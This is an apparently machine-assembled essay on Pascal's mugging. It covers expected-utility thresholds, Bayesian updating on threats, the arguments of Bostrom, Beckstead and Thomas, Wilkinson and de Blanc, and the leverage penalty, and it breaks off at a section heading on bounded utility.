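# Responding to threats whose claimed size is chosen to exploit an expected-utility rule

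## The mugger's threat and the rule it exploits

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will cause. A stranger makes a small demand and claims, without evidence, that enormous but finite stakes depend on the agent's response. An agent that weights the value of each outcome by its probability may calculate that it should give in, however little it believes him, if the claimed stakes are large enough, and the stranger can make them as large as he needs.

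The name and the first version of the threat come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post on artificial intelligence and probability, *Pascal's Mugging*. A man demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" (from outside the simulated world in which, he implies, his victim lives) to run a computer that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people if he isn't paid. The carets stand for arrows in Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. With two arrows, 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three to the power of three and so on, 7,625,597,484,987 layers high. The mugger's number has four arrows and is far too large to picture by comparison with atoms or grains of sand.

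The number matters because its description is so short. Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives each hypothesis a probability according to the length of the shortest computer program for it, with every extra bit halving the probability. If one more arrow adds eight bits, going from 3^^3 to 3^^^3 divides the probability by 256 but raises the number of victims from under eight trillion to a tower of threes trillions of layers high. Yudkowsky granted that "magic powers" would need a much longer program than the two English words suggest, which makes the probability far smaller than one would naively think, but still not nearly small enough to cancel the stakes. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would give a result that is, for all practical purposes, still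 3^^^^3.

The case takes its name from Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God worthwhile at any probability. Yudkowsky thought the Wager easy to answer. There are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and infinite rewards are all the same size, so one can argue that they cancel. Finite stakes do not cancel as easily. One reader of the post objected that refusing to pay might be as likely to save the 3^^^^3 people as to kill them. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. If so, even a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives, outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

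### Expected utility and the threshold

The mugger exploits the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent prefers it, and its weight is the probability that the act leads to it. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without an umbrella 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees a utility of 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

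The same entry then changes the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the rule recommends leaving it. Expected utility depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, not only on their order. The mugger can exploit this by supplying just one of the magnitudes, without changing what his victim wants or fears.

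Let c be the loss from complying, m the claimed size of the harm, and p the probability that the threat is real, meaning that the sender will do the harm if the agent refuses and will not if it complies. Refusing then has an expected loss of p × m, and complying has a loss of c. The threshold rule is therefore to comply when p × m is greater than c.

Suppose p is one in a million, c is $5, and a life counts the same as a dollar, which absurdly overvalues the dollar but keeps the arithmetic simple. A threat against four million people then carries an expected loss of 4, so the agent refuses. At five million the two sides balance, and at 5,000,001 the agent pays. In general, the agent pays whenever the claimed number exceeds c/p. An agent a thousand times more sceptical, with p at one in a billion, pays once the claim exceeds five billion. The sender doesn't need to know p exactly. He can guess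 low, because overshooting the threshold does him no harm, and with a number as large as 3^^^^3 he doesn't need to estimate p at all.

The mugger can also keep the claim fixed and raise his demand. With p still at one in a million, an agent following the rule would meet any demand below 50 when the threat is against 50 million people. Early comments under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that someone who really could destroy unseen populations would do better to exaggerate by an order of magnitude or two and ask for six dollars, or ten. They also pointed out that an agent known to pay on such grounds could expect many more people to make threats with large numbers.

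### Where the probability comes from

So far p has been a given. To arrive at it, an agent that reasons well starts with a prior probability, its degree of belief before seeing the evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to revise that to a posterior probability. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

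MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) works through a case in which a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.005. A test comes up positive 99 per cent of the time when the hypothesis is true and 2 per cent of the time when it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.02, or about 50. A positive result therefore raises the odds from about 0.005 to 1 to about 1 to 4, which means the hypothesis is still more likely false than true despite the strong evidence.

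For a threat, the evidence is that somebody has made this particular claim:

posterior odds that the threat is real = prior odds × P(claim of m, if real) / P(claim of m, if not real)

Suppose that for every stranger who could and would carry out such a threat there are ten million who could not or would not, and that the capable ones make the threat ten times as often. The posterior odds are then one to a million, close to the figure used above. But the numerator and the denominator both depend on m. A bluffer, who cannot or will not do what he says, picks the claim only for its effect, so he may use large numbers quite differently from a capable sender. An agent updates naively if it ignores this and gives every claim the same credibility, regardless of its size and who gains from it.

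Naive updating lets the expected stakes in the threshold rule grow without limit. If p stays at one in a million, the expected stakes after the claim are 1 for a claim of a million and 1,000 for a claim of a billion. If p instead fell in exact proportion as m rose, the expected stakes would be 1 for every claim, and no claim would reach the cost of 5. The threat therefore works only if the victim's p falls more slowly than m rises.

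In *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), a mugger makes offers that Blaise Pascal at first resists, but later makes him vulnerable to them. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal in which Pascal hands over his wallet now and gets back double its contents tomorrow, or ten times. Pascal declines. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and when Pascal answers "1 in a 1,000", he offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses. His wallet holds 10 livres, and he says one in a thousand might be right for a promise of 100 livres, but he thinks he is much less likely to receive 20,000 and doubts that the man has the money.

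The mugger then offers happy days of life instead of money. Pascal values these without any upper bound, and the mugger claims he can supply any finite number of them by magic from the Seventh Dimension. Before naming a number, he asks Pascal for a single probability that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal puts the probability of the powers alone at one in a quadrillion, and of the powers together with the promise-keeping at one in 10 quadrillion. He values his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair bet. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

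Peter Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009), a reply in the same issue of the journal, reduces the exchange to a children's game. In this "Very Simple Game", two players each name a number and the higher one wins, so nobody wants to go first. Baumann then restates the rule without changing the game: the second player wins if his number, multiplied by one over the first player's number, is more than 1. Pascal has gone first by committing himself to a probability of one in 10 quadrillion for any promise, whatever its size. Baumann also notes that the mugger did not object when Pascal earlier rated the bigger promise as less likely.

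*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 forum post, offers a reason for Pascal to agree to the same probability whatever amount the mugger promises. Every promise depends on magic, and a mugger who has magic can deliver a quadrillion days as easily as a thousand, so Pascal's belief should follow the probability that the mugger has it. This seems right about what a real magician could do, but it leaves out how often a man without magic would name such an amount, which is one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio.

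### Hazards, warnings and threats

Many of the large numbers a decision-maker faces do not come from a mugger, and game theorists have a standard way to distinguish the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a river with three bridges: a safe one, one under a cliff that sheds rocks, and one infested with cobras. A traveller can watch for a while, estimate the danger at 10 per cent for the rocks and 20 per cent for the snakes, and choose accordingly, because neither rocks nor cobras conceal their patterns from an observer. If the traveller is instead a fugitive with an armed pursuer waiting on the far bank, which bridge is dangerous depends on which one the pursuer expects him to take, and she is trying to work that out.

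The size of an asteroid on a collision course doesn't depend on how cautious the agent is, or on whether the agent has a decision rule at all. An engineer with nothing to gain, who reports that a dam above a town of 40,000 may fail, can be mistaken or alarmist, but she takes the figure of 40,000 from the town's population. The mugger's figure reflects his victim's threshold for complying and carries hardly any information about the world. He divides what the victim would lose by complying by the probability the victim assigns to the threat, then adds a margin, so he would have named twice the number to a victim who was twice as sceptical.

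Asteroids and honest engineers' reports can also raise hard questions about tiny probabilities, but that evidence doesn't depend on the agent's decision rule. When a sender picks a number for its effect on the agent, the agent's rule helps cause the evidence it has to weigh, so how to respond to him is a separate problem. Real cases can be mixed. Someone raising money for protection against a real asteroid reports a natural hazard but also profits from the figure, so one would want to know how much of it is based on observation.

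The engineer gives a warning, whereas the mugger makes a threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a threat as a declaration that the speaker will do something if the other party does not comply, even though he would plainly prefer not to do it at that point. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police has good reason to call them, so Schelling would class this as a warning, but saying that he will shoot is a threat. Reichberg and Syse, in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, focus on what the speaker undertakes. A threat commits the speaker to an act and directs the hearer to do something, whereas a warning only asserts that something is so. In an example they borrow from Martin Gunderson, a dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her, but if he says that he will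 do it intentionally, he is threatening her.

The two accounts differ slightly. Robert Nozick pointed out that a man can threaten someone while secretly hoping his victim will resist, which seems to violate Schelling's condition. Reichberg and Syse answer that the threatener only has to convey reluctance, not feel it. They also count bluffs as threats, since the bluffer means to appear committed.

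The mugger would have to choose to carry out his threat after the agent refused. By then, killing 3^^^^3 people would not earn him five dollars, so the agent has to ask why he would do it as well as whether he could. Schelling's general answer is that a threat of this kind fails unless the sender can commit himself to it or show that he would have a motive to carry it out. The mugger does neither. In a footnote, Schelling adds that no threat is too large to be an effective deterrent unless its size makes it less credible, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. An agent that updates naively does not count a threat's size against its credibility, so a mugger can make the threat as large as he needs to.

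Bostrom's mugger promises a benefit instead of threatening harm. The expected-utility calculation is the same, with a gain in place of an averted loss. His promise is no more reliable than the threat, because by the next day he has the wallet and no evident reason to return.

Yudkowsky was concerned about machines. He imagined an AI built on some workable approximation to Solomonoff induction, and a philosopher who tries the mugging on it as a joke. A person would laugh and act on the assumption that the mugger just wanted money. An AI, he wrote, "is its code". It has no separate faculty for judging the result unreasonable, so a tiny probability of 3^^^^3 deaths could override everything else in its calculations, including the fate of the Earth. He said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not state the principle behind his refusal, and he put the question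 to any philosophers who might be reading.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory. Writers in philosophy and game theory have given five main answers to the narrower question of how to respond to a sender who chooses the stakes. Some hold that the agent should still follow the expected-utility calculation, and pay if its best estimates favour paying. Others would add a limit, such as a ceiling on utility, a probability below which the agent ignores an outcome, or the penalty on claims to affect very many people that Robin Hanson suggested in a comment in 2007. A third group treats the size of the claim as evidence against the sender; Laplace anticipated this idea with his example of a witness reporting a draw from an urn. Game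 theorists treat the claim as a move by a player with his own interests, and ask what it can convey when each side is doing the best it can against the other. A fifth group would have the agent commit in advance to refusing threats, so that a sender who knows the policy gains nothing by making one.

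## The view that the agent should follow the expected-utility sum

The simplest answer to the mugger is to keep the rule and pay if paying has the higher expected utility. Few people like that verdict, so a defender of the rule has to show that the probability of the threat doesn't shrink as fast as the claimed stakes grow, and that a vast stake should still affect the agent's choice when its probability is tiny.

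### How a short description names a huge number

Solomonoff induction, which Yudkowsky had in mind, starts from a complexity-based prior that gives a program L bits long a weight of 2^-L. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, describes the theory as combining Occam's razor with Epicurus's principle of multiple explanations, which tells a reasoner to keep every explanation that fits the evidence. This principle stops the agent from giving the mugger's story a probability of zero.

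How well such a prior protects the agent depends on which number the mugger picks. A typical hundred-digit number has no pattern, so a program that outputs it has to store every digit, which takes about 332 bits. Its weight is then about one in 10^100, and the weight times the number is roughly 1. A mugger who drew his numbers at random would therefore fail. But 10^100 has a short description. If that takes 40 bits, the weight is about one in a trillion and the product is around 10^88. Describing the mugger's magic powers adds the same length whichever number he names, so it shrinks both products by the same factor.

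A harsher penalty on length, such as one that squares the length first, doesn't help, because the largest number that a program of L bits can print eventually outgrows every function of L that a computer can calculate, including any penalty the agent could calculate. The agent could instead lower the probability in proportion to the number of victims, as Hanson suggested. But with a prior of one in 3^^^^3, it would go on disbelieving the mugger even if he worked his magic in front of it for years.

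### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

The second point, about tiny probabilities of vast stakes, has been defended more thoroughly. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999 squared, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent. They make 50,000 trades.

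| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Probability that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 | about 5 × 10^692 |
| 2,301 | 10^2,301 | about 0.1 | about 10^2,300 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^-22 | about 2 × 10^49,978 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so an agent that maximises expected years accepts all of them and almost certainly dies that night. Yet it is hard to say where the agent should have stopped, because at every step it seems foolish to turn down ten times as much life to avoid an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of death.

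Beckstead and Thomas argue that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three drawbacks. The first, which they call timidity, is that at least one of the trades is not worth making, however large the prize. The second, which they call recklessness, is that the whole chain is worth following, even though it exchanges a certain good for almost no chance of a bigger one. The third is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, so "better than" is not transitive. They say little about this third option except that their arguments could count in its favour. But if the first ticket in the table is also better than the last, the ranking runs in a circle and no ticket is best.

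Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, which Wilkinson (2022) defends in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. According to fanaticism, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain. Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit, but Wilkinson tries to derive it from weaker premises, so that people who reject the theory would still have to accept fanaticism.

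The order of the terms in that definition matters for the mugging, because fanaticism fixes the probability first and then lets the stakes grow. The mugging follows that order only if the victim updates naively, as Bostrom's Pascal did when he gave the same probability to any promise. A fanatic can consistently refuse the mugger if the probability they assign to the promise falls faster than the promised payoff rises. The arguments for fanaticism therefore defend the rule against the charge that it overrates long shots, but leave open what probability the mugger's promise should be assigned.

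The mugger also threatens a harm, while the devil offers a benefit. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) states the thesis for both benefits and harms. For harms, the thesis is that for every bad outcome, there is a tiny chance of some extreme disaster that is even worse. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend for harms. One might believe that extra years of happy life eventually add almost nothing, but extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they pile up. Someone timid about harms would sometimes refuse a huge cut in the amount of suffering because it came with a slightly higher probability of suffering.

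### What it costs to stop trading

Wilkinson answers the objection that fanaticism seems mad by arguing that people's intuitions about small probabilities are too poor to settle the question. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1 per cent as zero, their sense that one in a quadrillion should count as zero is weak evidence that it should.

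He also argues that a policy of taking long shots should eventually benefit the world as a whole, because many people make moral decisions and the average result of a gamble approaches its expected value over enough independent choices. This argument is weaker for muggers, because their claims are not independent. If there is no magic, none of them has any, and paying a million of them would lose the money every time.

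The stronger arguments for this view are objections to the alternatives. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that this is no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives, however large. But suppose the raffle is changed so that a win has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1 per cent chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. This is surely an improvement. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such steps, a win with a fault saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. Anyone who accepts each step, and thinks that "better than" is transitive, must rank this raffle above the original, which contradicts the timid theory.

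Wilkinson's version starts from a denial of fanaticism. Suppose that no prize at odds of one in a billion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, but that some prize at those odds is better than saving one life for certain. Now multiply the number of lives saved in both options by 1,000. The safe option now saves 1,000 lives, so by the first assumption the long shot is no longer better, even though both options grew by the same factor. Wilkinson finds this absurd, because he takes the value of an outcome to be the total value of all the lives it contains, and on that view the thousandth life is worth as much as the first.

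Suppose that no prize is large enough for a one-in-a-billion chance of it to be better than a certain but trivial benefit. The probability can be raised from one in a billion to certainty in steps as small as we like. At some step, it must be true that no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the slightly higher one. Nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to know which side of that step they are on.

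The remaining problems involve places the agent cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas construct a case in which one project would create a trillion times as many lives as another, with a trillion times the probability, yet a timid theory still doesn't rank it higher, because some lives might exist anyway in a distant galaxy. Wilkinson's example is the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know little. He supposes that an agent is uncertain in the right way about how much good that civilisation contained. He shows that when this uncertainty is added to both options, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some totals. Almost everyone accepts that such an option is better, so the agent must prefer the long shot. Yet it knows that if it spent years on research and learned the truth, it would deny that the long shot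 was better, whatever the truth was. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection and regards it as worse than anything fanaticism implies.

However, that objection also applies to the fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas build a gamble with a 1/2 chance of one prize, a 1/4 chance of a second, a 1/8 chance of a third, and so on forever. They choose the prizes so that a 1/2^n chance of the nth prize is better than getting the previous prize for certain, which a fanatic will always grant is possible. The whole gamble is then better than any prize it could yield. Suppose a fanatic holds one such gamble and can exchange it for an independent copy. Whatever the first gamble yields, the fanatic will prefer the copy once it learns the result. It knows this in advance, but it cannot prefer the copy yet because the two gambles are identical.

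Infinite value is also a problem for fanatics. If a large enough finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize makes any chance worth taking, however small. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they spend nearly all their resources on research into infinite value, and would not stop unless they were certain it would fail.

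Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent can't escape fanaticism just by doubting it strongly, if it treats uncertainty about values in the same way as uncertainty about facts. Suppose that the agent and every theory it takes seriously rank gambles by expected utility, and that the agent accepts any ranking on which all the theories agree. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + ... + αₙuₙ, with every weight positive. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so even a slight belief in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless. The agent can avoid this by acting on whichever theory it finds most likely, but then it is no longer using expected utility for uncertainty about values.

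On balance, these arguments make it hard to reject a gamble just because it is unlikely to succeed. They do less to show that the expected-utility rule is sound, as the endless gamble already suggests. The problem with the rule is much more general for an agent with a complexity-based prior.

### When there is no sum to follow

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent facing an unknown environment that takes a number as input and returns a number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. His theorem has two main conditions. First, the agent must give a positive probability to every computable function that fits its observations, and each of these probabilities must stay above a positive lower bound that a computer could calculate. Second, the agent's utility function must be unbounded,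 and its absolute value must always be at least that of some computable function that grows without limit. Under these conditions, the expected utility of the new input does not converge. If the utility function is itself computable, expected utilities converge if and only if it is bounded.

The proof generalises the mugger's trick. It lists all computer programs in order and defines B(x) as the largest output that any of the first x programs gives on the new input. B eventually overtakes any function that a computer can calculate, for the same reason that short programs can output enormous numbers. For each record-setting program, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis about the environment that agrees with everything the agent has observed, and under which the new input yields a utility at least as large in size as the program's output. The computable lower bound limits how fast the probabilities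 of these hypotheses can shrink, and B grows faster than that. So for infinitely many of them, probability times utility has a size of at least 1. The expected-utility sum therefore can't settle on a finite value, because its terms would have to shrink towards zero.

Two years later, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result from an agent that acts once to one that acts and observes repeatedly. This is the setting of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that compares whole policies by expected utility. Utility here depends on the agent's endless sequence of perceptions. De Blanc assumes that a program can compute a guaranteed minimum utility from a finite stretch of perceptions, and that these minimums have no upper limit. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below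 in the same way, as it would be for an agent that cares about each of the mugger's victims, every policy's expected utility is undefined. More experience doesn't change this, because the proof holds after any finite history.

In the mugging, this means that the agent's calculation fails even before the mugger makes his threat. The threat is one term among infinitely many, and others are just as large. Neither paying nor refusing has a defined expected utility, so the argument that the agent should pay because the sum favours it relies on a sum that covers only the outcomes the mugger has mentioned. The problem arises when an agent applies the rule to everything it considers possible. It doesn't refute fanaticism, which compares gambles with only two outcomes.

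De Blanc lists some ways to avoid his theorem's result. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or it could have a utility function that no computer can calculate, for which the expected values may be finite. If it cared about something other than its perceptions, the theorem wouldn't apply, though the sums might still diverge. He admits that it is questionable to assume the agent cares only about its perceptions, which is like assuming that a person cares about their perception of their family and not about the family. He thinks the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function, which would change the rule's usual inputs.

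Even when the expected-utility sums are finite, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to more general utility functions, gives an example in which the agent should take a particular action at some point, but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper excludes such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that what happens far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the total.

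### Rewards that the mugger leaves out

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) try to keep classical expected utility while letting Pascal keep his wallet. They continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal, who assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He gives a promise of x days of bliss a probability of 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)). His expected gain is therefore always less than a millionth of a day of bliss, so no single promise is worth his wallet.

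The mugger then introduces his Boss. She has arranged that whenever he would offer x days, 2^x colleagues silently make the same offer. Pascal had guessed that the chance of being offered x days was 1/2^x, and the colleagues cancel that factor exactly. The remaining terms in his sum rise towards one in a million and never shrink, so the total grows without limit, as in de Blanc's proofs. Dividing everything by 1,000 quadrillion, because the story about the Boss is so unlikely, makes no difference. Pascal can switch to a probability that falls exponentially, but the mugger points out that his only reason to do so is to keep his wallet.

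Suppose Pascal refuses, and one of the colleagues then gives him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. That is outlandish, but so is the mugger's story, and Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely. The mugger mentioned only the remote rewards for paying. If each of these is matched by a reward for refusing of equal size and probability, and vice versa, Pascal can ignore them all and consider only his 10 livres. One could reply similarly to a threat by supposing that unseen beings will kill 3^^^^3 people because the agent paid.

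This is the "many gods" reply to Pascal's Wager, and Hiller and Hasan note that it doesn't justify ignoring small risks in general. Driving a car might make the climate worse and might conceivably make it better, but worse is more likely, so the two possibilities don't cancel. The stranger accepts that the same reasoning applies to the mugger, saying that if the two sets of rewards turn out to be unequal, "maybe he should take your offer".

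If Pascal's chances of bliss are only roughly equal whether or not he pays, the mugger needs to make a larger offer, but he can always name a larger number. Suppose Pascal thinks the chance is about one in 10 quadrillion either way, but greater by one part in a million if he pays. The difference is 10^-22. If the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, paying has an expected gain of about nine seconds of bliss, much less than the one happy day at which Pascal values his wallet. But if the difference stays the same when the mugger raises his offer to 10^24 days, the expected gain is 100 days and Pascal should pay.

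If the balance were exact, however, so that paying and refusing carried the same chance of every remote reward, the only difference would be that Pascal keeps his wallet by refusing. He could then see that refusing is better without calculating either sum, so the argument would work even where de Blanc's theorems show that both sums are undefined.

But an exact balance is hard to believe once the mugger has spoken. Beforehand, Pascal had no more reason to expect bliss from giving his wallet away than from keeping it. Now someone who might be able to supply it has told him which choice he will reward, and, as a reader of Yudkowsky's post observed, people keep their word a little more often than chance. Hiller and Hasan answer in a footnote that the speech is evidence against the mugger, because a being with such powers would hardly need to ask for a wallet. That is a good reason to think he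 has no powers, but it doesn't show that, if he has them, he is as likely to reward a refusal as a payment. To offset what remains of his promise, the unspoken rewards for refusing would have to exceed those for paying. A reason to expect that would have to come from evidence about who makes such offers and why, not from symmetry.

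## The view that the agent needs a built-in limit

Another way to stop the mugger is to change the calculation so that very large numbers can't dominate it. The agent could start from a very low probability that it will ever decide the fate of many people, cap the utility of any outcome, or ignore outcomes that are too unlikely. None of these changes requires the agent to assess the mugger himself. But he may know the limit and plan around it, so each limit has to be judged by how much he can still extract.

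### A penalty on deciding the fate of many

In a 2007 comment quoted in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Robin Hanson proposed assuming that outcomes in which many people suffer are only weakly correlated with what a random stranger says he can bring about. The essay applies this idea to the victim, who would have more influence than Napoleon, Stalin and Mao combined if the mugger really could hurt 20 quadrillion people. None of those people would have such a mugger of their own, so the chance of being the one person who does might be about one in 20 quadrillion, which would cancel the size of the threat.

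Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty and supported it with a counting argument. Suppose that at most ten people share responsibility for any one outcome, and that at most ten such outcomes determine how a person's life goes. Each person's life then has at most 100 deciders, so a population of M people contains at most 100M pairs of a decider and a person affected. Each decider with power over m people accounts for m of these pairs, so there are at most 100M/m such deciders. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 100/m chance of being one.

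Write this prior as k/m, and suppose the agent sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of L. While the probability remains small, it rises to about L × k/m. The expected stakes are then

(L × k/m) × m = L × k

and m has dropped out. With k at 1, no evidence, and a life again counted as a dollar, every threat has expected stakes of 1, too little to make the agent pay 5. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise this to 1,000, whatever number the sender had named. The sender gains nothing by adding arrows to his number and has to produce evidence instead, and a trick that any fraud could perform barely counts as evidence.

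The mugger can still gain by dividing his demand. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a mugger who wants $20 and asks for a penny 2,000 times, with a small promise each time. If the agent's probabilities fall faster than the promises grow, it may accept all the small deals but reject a single large one with the same totals. A penalty in exact proportion to the promise doesn't prevent this, although the essay claims it does. Suppose an agent refuses to pay $5 in response to a threat against a million people because the expected stakes are only $1. The mugger could instead make 500 demands for one cent, each backed by a threat against 2,000 people. Each threat would have a probability of 1 in 2,000 and expected stakes of $1, a hundred times the cent demanded, so an agent that considered them one at a time would hand over the whole $5. The agent should treat them as a single threat against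 a million people, since the same man either has the power to carry them out or doesn't.

The leverage penalty is also too weak if a life is worth much more than a dollar, because $5 is then a bargain for one expected life. To fix this, Yudkowsky kept the complexity-based prior's penalty on long descriptions too. This also keeps the agent's sums finite. Under the leverage penalty alone, a possible mugger with power over m people adds 1 to the expected stakes, another with power over m + 1 people adds 1 more, and the total grows forever. With both penalties, the contributions shrink fast enough for the total to converge. If the leverage penalty covers everything the agent values, de Blanc's theorem does not apply to the combined prior, because the theorem assumes that probabilities stay above a limit that a computer could calculate.

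Hanson's version covers only the number of people hurt. A sender who knew this could threaten one person with trillions of years of pain, or promise the victim himself an enormous number of happy days, as Bostrom's mugger did. The agent could count moments of life instead of people, because in a life that long very few moments could be the one on which all the rest depend. But a harm could also be enormous because of its intensity in a single moment, and counting moments doesn't show that such harms are unlikely.

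The best-known objection is that such a limit can make the agent dismiss strong evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power of 10^100. The victim puts his chance of having that much influence at one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears a hole in the sky, a giant image of the mugger appears in it, and people in the next street scream. The victim is still certain that the offer is false, because the chance that his neurons misfired and produced the whole scene would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

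The same agent would sometimes have to reject well-supported scientific theories. Suppose a colleague finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data, and the equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people. Anyone alive today who could help to prevent or cause human extinction could then affect a googolplex of lives. The agent would have to reject the equations, however well they fit the data, because they imply that it could affect so many people.

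One reply is that the agent can behave sensibly even if its beliefs hardly change. If the hole in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion, the probability of the mugger's story rises from one in a googolplex to a billion in a googolplex. With a googolplex of lives at stake, paying would save a billion lives in expectation, so the victim pays while remaining almost certain that the offer is a lie. Yudkowsky found this suspiciously clever, though he preferred it to a victim who ignores the sky. The victim's state of mind is strange, but the penalty still gives the protection it was meant to give, because the display has the same effect on the agent's decision however many lives the mugger claims are at stake.

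Yudkowsky himself would doubt the prior. A well-calibrated agent would almost never see strong evidence for something it had given a probability of 10^-100, so an agent that does see it has probably misjudged the prior and should reconsider it. The mugger can answer that if the victim would take him seriously after seeing the sky open, the victim must already give his story a probability at least as large as the chance of seeing that and being convinced by it. Yudkowsky replied that a reasoner with limited computing power can't work out everything its beliefs imply, and may correct them when it sees the evidence without having to correct them when asked to imagine it.

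That is a reasonable account of how people learn, but it makes the agent easier to exploit. A sender who knows about it needs only a display convincing enough to make the agent abandon its prior. If the new probability no longer depends on the number of lives, the expected loss again grows in proportion to that number, and the sender can name any number he likes.

Another objection is that the penalty makes ordinary large-scale action look hopeless. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of global warming. If humanity lasts for centuries or millennia, a solution would affect billions or trillions of people, so an agent with the penalty should start with odds of one in hundreds of billions or worse that humanity will have any effect. The essay argues that this is far too pessimistic.

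But everyday evidence can overcome odds of that size. Overcoming odds of one in a trillion takes about 40 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky considers a harder case in which the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life and the roughly hundred billion humans who have lived so far are responsible for all of it. The prior probability of being in that position is about 10^-68. Overcoming it takes 226 bits, and the eyes send the brain about a megabit every second. If only early inhabitants of Earth have experiences like ours, looking around a room is enough to establish that one is among them. This argument is weaker if there are many simulations of people like us, since the simulated people would see the same room. Either way, the victim of a mugging has no comparable evidence to distinguish a stranger with power over 3^^^^3 people from an ordinary fraud who tells the same story.

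The counting argument also assumes that the number of people is finite. In an infinite population, everyone could have power over a million others, so such power need not be rare. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the agent's protection would then depend on what cosmologists currently believe about the size of the universe.

### A ceiling on utility

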